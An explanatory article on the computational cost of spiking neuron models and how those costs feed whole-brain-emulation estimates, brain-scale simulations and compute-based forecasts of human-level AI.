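# Spiking neural networks in estimates of brain emulation cost, hardware efficiency and AI timelines

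## Spiking neuron models and what they cost to compute

A spiking neural network is a model of nerve cells that communicate by brief pulses instead of continuously varying numbers. Neuroscientists use these networks to study the brain, and engineers build them into chips. People also use them to estimate how much computation it would take to emulate a human brain, how much energy brain-like hardware could save, or how much computation human-level AI might need. They often start with the computation needed to simulate one spiking neuron and multiply it by the number of neurons. Published figures for a single neuron differ by a factor of several hundred.

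A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential. *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1997) gives typical values of about −70 millivolts (mV) at rest and −50 mV for the threshold at which the cell fires. When the potential crosses that threshold, the cell produces a spike, an all-or-nothing pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, many of them on branching input fibres, the dendrites. Each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's potential by a few millivolts at most, and the change soon fades, so a neuron usually needs several spikes to arrive close together before it fires. After a spike, the neuron cannot fire again for a few milliseconds, which is called the refractory period.

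The unit of computation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation). FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A neuron model that uses 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond needs 5,000 FLOP/s to keep pace with a real neuron.

### From ion currents to a threshold

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the spike by the flow of ions, or charged atoms, through channels in the membrane. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, give the membrane equation in a form equivalent to this:

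C dV/dt = I − gK n⁴(V − EK) − gNa m³h(V − ENa) − gL(V − EL)

Here V is the membrane potential, I is the input current and C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The three subtracted terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a leak of other ions. Each g is a conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and describe how open the channels are. Each follows its own equation, dx/dt = α(V)(1 − x) − β(V)x, where x is n, m or h, and the opening and closing rates α and β depend on the voltage.

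These four equations produce the spike without any further rule. Input raises V, which makes m rise quickly, and sodium flows in and raises V further. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and n rises, which lets potassium flow out until V has dropped back.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model replaces all this with one equation and a rule:

τ dV/dt = −(V − Vrest) + RI; if V ≥ Vth, record a spike and set V to Vrest

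R is the membrane's resistance, and τ = RC sets how fast the voltage leaks away. The model includes the summing of inputs and the leak, but represents a spike only by its time. *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model* states that the voltage and conductance changes that drive a spike "do not form part of the model".

A computer runs this model in time steps. For example, suppose τ is 10 ms, the resting potential is −70 mV, the threshold is −50 mV and a steady input supplies RI = 60 mV. With steps of 1 ms, each new V is the old V plus one tenth of (−70 − V + 60). From rest, the potential climbs to −64 mV after 1 ms, −58.6 after 2 ms, −53.7 after 3 ms and −49.4 after 4 ms. The last value is above the threshold, so the program records a spike and resets V to −70. With a weaker input of RI = 15 mV, the potential would level off at −55 mV and the neuron would never fire. Each step takes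 four arithmetic operations and one comparison with the threshold.

Eugene Izhikevich's model of 2003 sits between the two. It has two variables, the voltage v and a slower recovery variable u that pulls the voltage back down:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I and du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 mV, the program resets v to a value c and adds d to u. Different values of the constants a, b, c and d make the model fire steadily, in bursts, or at a rate that slows as the input continues. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) lists 20 such behaviours of real neurons. Izhikevich's model can reproduce all of them. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues report that Hodgkin–Huxley can reproduce at least 17 and leaky integrate-and-fire can reproduce three.

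In this form, all three are point neurons, which give the cell a single voltage and no spatial extent, although there is evidence that dendrites do some computing of their own. Compartment models divide the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and often its own Hodgkin–Huxley currents. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) describes methods for solving a large class of these models with computation that grows in proportion to the number of pieces, so a cell of 1,000 pieces takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as a cell of one. The extra detail does not guarantee realism. *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* ran three simple tests on three published compartment models of one type of cortical neuron and found that they performed poorly outside the problems they were designed for. Which details a faithful emulation needs is still an open question, according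 to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

### Operations per simulated millisecond

The best-known operation counts come from Izhikevich, who counted the operations that each of eleven models needs to advance by 1 ms. He assumed forward Euler, the method used in the worked example, which computes the current rate of change and holds it fixed for the whole step. His results for four of the models follow, including FitzHugh–Nagumo, a two-variable simplification of Hodgkin–Huxley that still traces the shape of the spike. The last column multiplies each count by 1,000, to cover one second, and by 10¹¹, a round figure for the number of neurons in a human brain.

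| Model | Step (ms) | FLOP per step | FLOP per simulated ms | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5×10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 1 | 13 | 13 | 1.3×10¹⁵ |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 0.25 | 18 | 72 | 7.2×10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 | 120 | 1,200 | 1.2×10¹⁷ |

By Izhikevich's count, Hodgkin–Huxley takes 240 times as many operations as integrate-and-fire, and the 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap draws on per-neuron estimates of this kind. The equations account for a factor of 24. The other factor of ten comes from the time step, because tracing the rise and fall of a spike requires smaller steps than recording only when it occurs. The Hodgkin–Huxley count also depends on Izhikevich's choice to count an exponential as ten operations. The rate functions contain six exponentials, so about half of the 120 operations per step depend on that choice. Parepko,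 Shulepin and Nasybullin (2026), in *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models*, still give the figures as 5, 13 and 1,200, even though they say they count an exponentiation as one operation, which would reduce the Hodgkin–Huxley figure to roughly 660.

A larger gap is that these counts cover only the neuron's own equations, leaving out synapses and dendrites. Izhikevich's paper addresses the choice of neuron model, not how neurons connect. For models that need little compute, the omitted operations far outnumber those counted. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses, each receiving ten spikes per second, and each spike requires one addition. That adds 100,000 FLOP/s per neuron, twenty times the 5,000 FLOP/s of the integrate-and-fire equation. The same additions would increase the 1.2 million FLOP/s of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron by less than a tenth.

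### What accuracy does to the ranking

In the worked example, the exact solution crosses the threshold at 4.05 ms, while the simulation with 1 ms steps puts the spike at 4 ms. Each interval starts from the previous spike's simulated time, so the error accumulates, and by the hundredth spike the simulated neuron runs more than 5 ms early. Smaller steps reduce the error but require proportionally more computation. Comparing models fairly therefore requires fixing the accuracy first, then finding the step size each model needs to reach it.

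Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, compared the computation required by three models under three numerical methods. Integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models needed similar amounts, whereas the 2004 figures for them differed by a factor of about 90.

Valadez-Godínez and colleagues simulated 100 ms of a neuron firing at about 70 spikes per second and compared the spike times with those of a very fine reference simulation. A score of 1 meant that all spikes coincided to within 2 ms, and 0 meant agreement no better than chance. With forward Euler and the 1 ms step used in the 2004 count, Izhikevich's model scored 0.32 and produced 9 spikes where the reference had 11. At 0.1 ms it produced the right number of spikes but scored only 0.19. It reached 1 at 0.01 ms, which requires 1,300 FLOP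 per simulated millisecond instead of 13. The integrate-and-fire model scored only 0.06 at 1 ms but was accurate at 0.1 ms.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model also needs finer time steps than the 2004 count assumed. The same experiments include forward Euler results for it only at steps of 0.01 ms or less, which require at least 12,000 FLOP per millisecond at 120 FLOP per step. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* reports wrong results for a Hodgkin–Huxley-type neuron at 0.05 ms and uses 0.005 ms.

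Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. Using forward Euler with a 0.01 ms step for all three models, Valadez-Godínez and colleagues measured 0.031 seconds of processor time for Hodgkin–Huxley, 0.009 for Izhikevich's model and 0.005 for integrate-and-fire. Hodgkin–Huxley took about six times as long as integrate-and-fire, although it needs 24 times as many operations per step. When each model ran with the method and step they judged best for it, Izhikevich's took 0.022 seconds, not far below Hodgkin–Huxley's 0.031.

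In a later paper, *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, the same team (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020) ranks Hodgkin–Huxley as the most accurate, efficient and least computationally demanding of the models, and Izhikevich's as the most demanding. They conclude that FLOP counts indicate computational demands in theory but not in practice. The ranking needs some care because it uses normalised measures. In 2017 the team divided each model's running time by that of its own most precise simulation, which favours a model whose precise simulation is slow. On that measure Hodgkin–Huxley at 0.01 ms scored slightly better than integrate-and-fire, despite taking six times as long in seconds. The 2020 result is good evidence against the figure of 13 FLOP, but much weaker evidence that Hodgkin–Huxley needs little computation.

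Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed. Tian and Zhou (2020), in *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks*, used time steps ten times larger than a standard method allowed and cut computation more than tenfold at high accuracy. Other programs take long steps while a neuron is quiet and short ones during a spike. *NeuroML-DB* found that the number of steps then grows roughly linearly with the number of spikes, so the computation a neuron requires depends on how often it fires.

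The lower brain-scale total, 5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is therefore a minimum for neurons without synapses, and it assumes a time step too long to give accurate spike times. The Hodgkin–Huxley total, 1.2×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is probably ten times too low for a straightforward implementation with accurate spike times, but perhaps about right for a more efficient one.

### Maass's theorem on spiking neurons

Another line of argument counts neurons instead of arithmetic operations. The computer scientist Wolfgang Maass sorted neural network models into three generations by what their units output. First-generation units, called threshold units, output 1 if the sum of their weighted inputs is high enough and 0 otherwise. Second-generation units pass the sum, y, through a smooth curve such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), and output a continuous value, which can be read as a neuron's firing rate. Third-generation units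 output spikes, so the timing of a spike can carry a value.

Maass then found a task that benefits from this use of time, the "element distinctness" function. It takes n numbers and must output 1 if any two are equal and 0 if every pair differs by at least 1. Either answer is acceptable for other inputs. Each number x reaches the spiking neuron as one spike at time T − cx, where T and c are constants. Spikes for equal numbers therefore arrive together, and spikes for numbers that differ by at least 1 arrive at least c apart. Two simultaneous spikes raise the potential twice as high as one spike does. If c is large enough, spikes at least c apart produce a lower peak. A single neuron with its threshold halfway between these two peaks computes the function, even with small timing errors.

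A network of sigmoidal units needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units (those between input and output) for the same job. The proof fixes all inputs but the first at chosen values, so that the network's output shows whether the first input matches one of them. Changing these values can make the network pick out any subset of any n − 1 test numbers. In a network of k units, those changes amount to shifting at most k thresholds, and the proof needs one more adjustable number, a scaling factor. Eduardo Sontag proved that a network with w adjustable numbers can have this flexibility for sets of at most 2w + 1 points. Hence n − 1 ≤ 2(k + 1) + 1, and k must be at least (n − 4)/2.

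Two spikes are rarely enough to make a cortical neuron fire, so Maass also analyzed a version in which six must coincide. In that version, the sigmoidal network needs at least 1,663 hidden units for a neuron with 10,000 synapses.

The theorem concerns one function, element distinctness, which suits coincidence detection unusually well, so it does not show that one biological neuron can generally replace 1,663 artificial ones. Artificial neurons do better on some other tasks. For example, three threshold units can test whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃, but no number of spiking neurons with the simplest, step-shaped responses can. The bound is also on the number of units, not on operations or energy. An ordinary program can solve element distinctness for 10,000 numbers by sorting them and comparing neighbours, which takes roughly 130,000 comparisons.

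The construction also relies on precise timing. In the six-spike version, any input that must leave the neuron silent has its 10,000 values spread over at least 3,333 units. For all those spikes to arrive within 100 ms, one unit would have to correspond to 0.03 ms, far less time than the voltage change caused by a spike lasts. Maass's earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Networks of Spiking Neurons*, considers spikes that can occur only at fixed time steps. With the coarsest time steps, a spiking network is equivalent to a network of threshold units. With finer steps, its computational power is closely related to that of a continuous-valued network whose outputs have a similar number of distinguishable levels.

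Researchers dispute whether brains use such timing. Maass presents a case for it based on the speed of visual processing. People can classify a visual pattern in about 100 ms, although the signal passes through at least ten synaptic stages, and a single cortical area can finish its part in 20 to 30 ms. The neurons involved usually fire fewer than 100 times per second, so each has time for only two or three spikes, too few to convey a rate precisely. The usual reply is that the brain can average over many cells at once. A hundred neurons firing 50 times per second produce about a hundred spikes in 20 ms. Maass also notes that neurons given the same current repeatedly fire with slightly varying delays, and that they are reliable only under certain conditions. His earlier paper called it an open problem whether rates or spikes are the better model of the brain.

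Whether the brain computes with spike rates or spike times also affects how much compute a simulation needs. If only rates count, an error of a few milliseconds in a single spike doesn't matter, and simple equations with fairly coarse time steps may be enough. If spike times count, a simulation needs the finer steps that raised Izhikevich's 13 FLOP a hundredfold.

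## The spiking-network estimate in the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

To scale an estimate from one neuron to a whole brain, one has to decide which parts of the brain to count and how often to update them. The best-known attempt is in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report known as the Roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In it, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a spiking network the size of a human brain would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They expected a machine that fast to cost $1 million by 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or by 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. Their arithmetic contains several small errors. Researchers have since run spiking simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, so the estimate can now be compared with real machines.

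### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" to mean a model that reproduces both a system's outputs and the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. They list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at the workshop. The first three are coarse and model the brain as modules that process information as in classic AI, then as regions and their connections, then as populations of neurons with averaged activity. Level 4 is the spiking neural network, which has individual spikes and synapses whose state can change. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages throughout the cell, usually in a compartment model. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Levels 7 to 9 cover proteins, the states of protein complexes and their location in the cell. Level 10 covers single molecules, and level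 11 covers quantum interactions.

A model can leave out the detail below one of these levels only if that detail makes no important difference, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An emulator of an old computer, for example, can ignore the electric currents in the original chip because the logic operations do not depend on their details. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow too. The Roadmap assumes that the brain has scale separation at some level between atoms and the whole organ. If it does not, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

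Level 4 is enough only if the cut-off lies at the level of spikes and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it plausible that a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry of a synapse. They are less optimistic about point neurons, because dendrites may do some of the computing.

In an informal poll, the workshop's attendees favoured levels 4 to 6, of which level 4 is the coarsest. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence about the brain, because the Roadmap does not give the number of votes, and the thirteen participants it names include philosophers, an economist and nanotechnology researchers as well as neuroscientists. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably required level 6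 or deeper.

### The arithmetic of level 4

For memory, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections with 8 bytes each, four to identify the target neuron and four for the connection's changing state, which totals 8,000 terabytes. (Four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion targets, so directly addressing each of 10¹¹ neurons would take a fifth byte.) Their processing figures for levels 3 to 6 follow, with the year in which they expected each speed to cost $1 million.

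| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | Stated FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10³ per ms per compartment | 10⁴ | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
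| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 substances each | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Multiplying the level 4 factors (10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second) gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the stated total, as Joseph Carlsmith noted in a 2020 report on the brain's computing power. In the Roadmap's trends, computing per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, so the correction delays the supercomputer date by about four years and the ordinary-computer date by about six.

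Level 5 has a similar problem. The table gives 10³ FLOP per compartment per millisecond, which implies a total of 10²¹. The stated total of 10²² is right only if each of the ten steps in a millisecond takes 10³ FLOP.

In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom make another estimate for much the same model, using 10⁴ Hodgkin–Huxley compartments for each of 10¹¹ neurons. They multiply these 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,200 FLOP to get 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But 1,200 is Izhikevich's count for one simulated millisecond, as their table of his results states. A full second takes 1,000 times as many operations, so the estimate should be 1.2×10²¹ FLOP/s. As printed, the Roadmap's two figures for a detailed electrical model differ by a factor of more than 8,000, but they nearly agree once both errors are corrected.

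The memory figure in the same appendix entry is misprinted as 1.12×10²⁸ bits. It should be 1.12×10¹⁷ bits, which is fourteen bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the misprinted figure as the top of the Roadmap's storage range.

### Counting steps or counting spikes

The level 4 figure assumes that a computer updates every synapse a thousand times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived. This is time-step counting. Event counting includes a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which is called a synaptic event. Elsewhere in the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom give two formulas from a 2007 review by Romain Brette and colleagues that count synapses in this second way. The cost per second of simulated time is roughly:

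Time-driven: cU·N/dt + cP·F·N·p

Event-driven: (cU + cS + cQ)·F·N·p

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, F the firing rate and dt the time step. A time-driven program updates every neuron at every step. Each update takes cU of computation, and each spike that crosses a synapse takes cP. An event-driven program jumps from one event to the next. At each event, it performs an update (cU), calculates when the receiving neuron will next fire (cS) and manages the queue of future events (cQ).

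A network of 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, firing once per second and simulated in steps of 0.1 ms, requires N/dt = 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10¹⁵ neuron updates per second and F·N·p = 1 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. With 5 FLOP for an integrate-and-fire update and one addition per event, the time-driven program needs 6×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1/1,700 of the corrected level 4 figure. The event-driven program needs no less computation, because each of its 10¹⁵ events also involves a neuron update. If the neurons fire ten times per second, the event-driven program needs ten times as much computation, while the time-driven program needs only 1.5×10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

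The lower count is valid for most spiking networks. If a synapse's state only decays between spikes, the program can calculate the decay when the next spike arrives. Updating every synapse at every step makes more sense when something such as local voltage or chemistry acts on the synapses continuously, which happens mostly in models at levels 5 and 6. For a typical level 4 model, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is therefore closer to an upper bound on the arithmetic than a lower bound. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive reduces the computation by a few orders of magnitude, although the savings can shrink in densely connected networks with many spikes.

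### Simulations at brain scale

By 2005, size alone no longer prevented the simulation of a spiking network about as large as the human brain. That year Izhikevich ran one with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, though one simulated second took 50 days. Three later simulations, all on far larger machines, are a better test of the Roadmap's estimate.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Seconds per simulated second |
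|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | At most 32 |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

The first is *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. The simulation ran on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times per second. The running time less than doubled even though there were more than four times as many spikes, which fits Brette's time-driven formula, where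 part of the computation does not depend on spikes.

The model is simple even for level 4. It uses 1 ms time steps and leaves out both learning and the time spikes take to travel. Neurons have 1,000 inputs on average in most regions and 100 in the cerebellum, whereas a human neuron can have 10,000. Those averages imply 23.9 trillion connections, half the reported number of synapses, perhaps because each connection has a fast and a slow type of receptor and the reported number includes both.

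*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) estimates that the run used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) to simulate about a tenth of the brain's synapses. It concludes that today's largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse, but this holds only for a simulation much slower than a brain. The paper estimates that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, about 20 times as many as the model. At the same efficiency, simulating all of them in real time would take 20 (for the extra synapses) × 65 (for the extra speed) × 10¹⁷, or about 10²⁰ FLOP/s of hardware.

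This is ten times the corrected level 4 figure, even though the network of Lu and colleagues needs less than 10¹⁵ FLOP per simulated second, at 5 FLOP per neuron update and one per synaptic event. In the 65 seconds it took to simulate one second, the hardware could have performed more than 6×10¹⁸ FLOP. Even if the model's receptors and random noise multiplied the arithmetic by ten, the processors would have spent nearly all their capacity on other work or on waiting.

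The largest run so far shows the same pattern. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, this time with delays, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They sustained 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes they used. They do not state how much biological time the run covered, so its slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

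The mouse simulation tests level 5 instead. A team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. Feng and colleagues give the simulation's estimated speed as 7.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If that speed applies to the run that took 32 seconds per simulated second, each neuron needed about 2.6×10¹⁰ FLOP per simulated second, and 10¹¹ such neurons would need 2.6×10²¹ FLOP/s to run in real time. This is close to the corrected level 5 figure, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the mouse neurons had hundreds of compartments each and the Roadmap assumes 10,000.

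### Why memory limits these runs

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the rate at which they can exchange data by only 1.4.

On LineShine, the Roadmap's level 4 model would spend much more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. The full machine has a peak of 2.7×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the 10¹⁹ operations for each simulated second would take about four seconds. But the program would also have to read 8,000 terabytes of synapse data a thousand times per simulated second. LineShine's fast memory can deliver about 1.8×10¹⁷ bytes per second in total, so the reading alone would take 44 seconds at full speed. In practice it would take longer, because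 the fast memory holds less than a fifth of the data. Event-driven handling of synapses avoids most of this traffic, but the remaining reads and messages are small and scattered, which makes them inefficient on current hardware. In the run by Feng and colleagues, messages between processes averaged only 357 bytes, while network links typically need messages of several kilobytes to approach full speed.

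### The forecast prices

The 2019 date depends on another error. It starts from Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 but cost about $100 million, not $1 million. The price formula in the Roadmap's own appendix accounts for this and gives 2026 or 2027 for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at $1 million, and 2030 for 10¹⁹.

Computing prices have not fallen as fast as the Roadmap's supercomputer formula predicted. The German supercomputer JUPITER reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers, and ranked fifth in the world in June 2026, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues give a typical cost of $600 million for a leading supercomputer, as of 2023, and a speed of 1.74×10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the American machine El Capitan. Together these figures imply roughly $340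 million for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 2.9 billion FLOP/s per dollar. For 2024, the supercomputer formula predicts 216 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The commodity formula, the slower trend behind the 2042 date, predicts 1.1 billion, which is much closer.

Computation costs less at lower precision. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus cluster, with its 100,000 H100 chips, at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. About a thousand of these chips would therefore supply 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They have sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a thousand would cost tens of millions. Newer chips provide more computation per dollar, but they would have to provide tens of times more than the H100 to meet the $1 million forecast for 2026, even at this precision.

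Whether 16 bits are enough depends on the program. Near −65 mV, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.06 mV apart. With the 10 ms time constant of the earlier worked example and steps of 0.1 ms, the voltage moves 1% of the way towards its steady value at each step. Once it is within 3 mV of that value, the change rounds to zero and the voltage stops changing. Storing the voltage relative to its resting value or keeping the neuron's state in 32 bits reduces the problem.

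*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) replaced the single dates with a range. It generated 100,000 random scenarios for the required level of detail (centred near level 5), the budget, computer prices, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. Of the scenarios in which emulation ever arrives, half have it by 2064 and 2.4% before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of them. That share fell to 32% when Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck. He describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the model is more useful for showing how much the results depend on them than for its dates.

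### Why a brain-sized simulation is not yet an emulation

The human-scale simulations have about as many neurons as a human brain, but they don't reproduce any person's actual connections. Lu and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how strongly small volumes of tissue, averaging 3.6 million neurons each, connect with one another, then drew the individual connections at random. The scans do not show the direction of a connection or which neurons it joins.

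The tests of the model are equally coarse. When the person in the scanner was at rest, the model's simulated blood-oxygen signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the person's, but Lu and colleagues had tuned the model to those same signals. For a task in which the person rated pictures, Lu and colleagues fitted only the input to a visual area and let the activity spread from there, and the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. Blood-oxygen signals change over seconds and combine the activity of very many cells, so many different networks of spiking neurons could match them equally well.

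Random wiring also makes the computing easier. CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time the neuron fires instead of storing them, which reduced memory use to 22% of the baseline in a smaller test. Izhikevich used a similar method in 2005, and Sandberg and Bostrom called his model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for that reason. A real brain's connections reflect its development and experience, so an emulation would have to store them and also change them. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation without any synaptic change would probably resemble "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new long-term memories.

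Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. It includes an accurate map of all connections, neurons with several compartments, synapses that can grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. Level 4 models of point neurons cannot meet this standard, which is a definition rather than a finding. They call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody yet knows how much detail is needed. Their own hardware estimates range from integrate-and-fire neurons to Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and leave out neuromodulators and long-term learning. On those assumptions, emulating a human brain would need a cluster on the scale of Colossus, provided that the links between chips were fast enough.

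They see the lack of data as a more fundamental limit than hardware. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The neurons in the mouse model are far more detailed than those in the human-scale models, but it too lacks learning and neuromodulators. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the mouse model, told GeekWire that being able to run a simulation of this size does not make it accurate or complete, and that biological realism would take much more experimental data.

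## From spike counts to forecasts of human-level AI

An AI system could write software or review a scientific paper as well as a person can without copying any particular person's wiring or most of the brain's chemistry. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to match human performance on such tasks. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it won't show the minimum number needed.

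Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used his work in a well-known forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Her median estimate was about 2050, which now looks much too late, though mainly for reasons other than the spike count.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Most of his estimate therefore comes from counting synaptic events.

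| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith's firing rates are low compared with those in earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10, and even these may overstate the average, because recording methods tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith gives most weight to an energy argument that Peter Lennie published in 2003. Spikes use energy, and the brain's supply is limited. Lennie calculated that this supply could sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per second in cortical neurons, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understated the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally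 uses. By this standard, the neurons in Lu and colleagues' simulation, which fired 7 to 30 times per second, were far too active. If Lennie is wrong and the true average is 10, the top of Carlsmith's range rises to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The low figure of one FLOP per event comes from modeling a synapse as a single stored number, its weight. Because a spike either arrives or doesn't, the program only has to add the weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential, with no multiplication. The addition need not be very precise. Carlsmith cites estimates of about 5 bits of information at a synapse and 6 to 7 bits for the membrane potential, and guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

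In a real synapse, the current that a spike triggers rises and fades over many milliseconds, and its shape can affect when the neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, estimated that computing this response takes 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for other things, such as the randomness with which synapses release their transmitter.

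At such low firing rates, computing whether a neuron fires can take more operations than processing its synapses. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive 0.1 spikes per second needs only 100 additions per second for its synapses, but 5,000 FLOP/s for the simplest integrate-and-fire equation. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The upper figure is close to Izhikevich's count for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. For 10¹¹ neurons, this again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the overall range barely changes. Carlsmith thinks that various models of learning would also fit within the range, but he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

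Most of the gap between this estimate and the Roadmap's corrected 10¹⁹ FLOP/s comes from updating every synapse at each time step. With 1 ms steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which is 1,000 times the number of synaptic events at one spike per second. The Roadmap also assumes 10 FLOP per update, while the simplest synapse model needs one. Together, these two choices account for the difference between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

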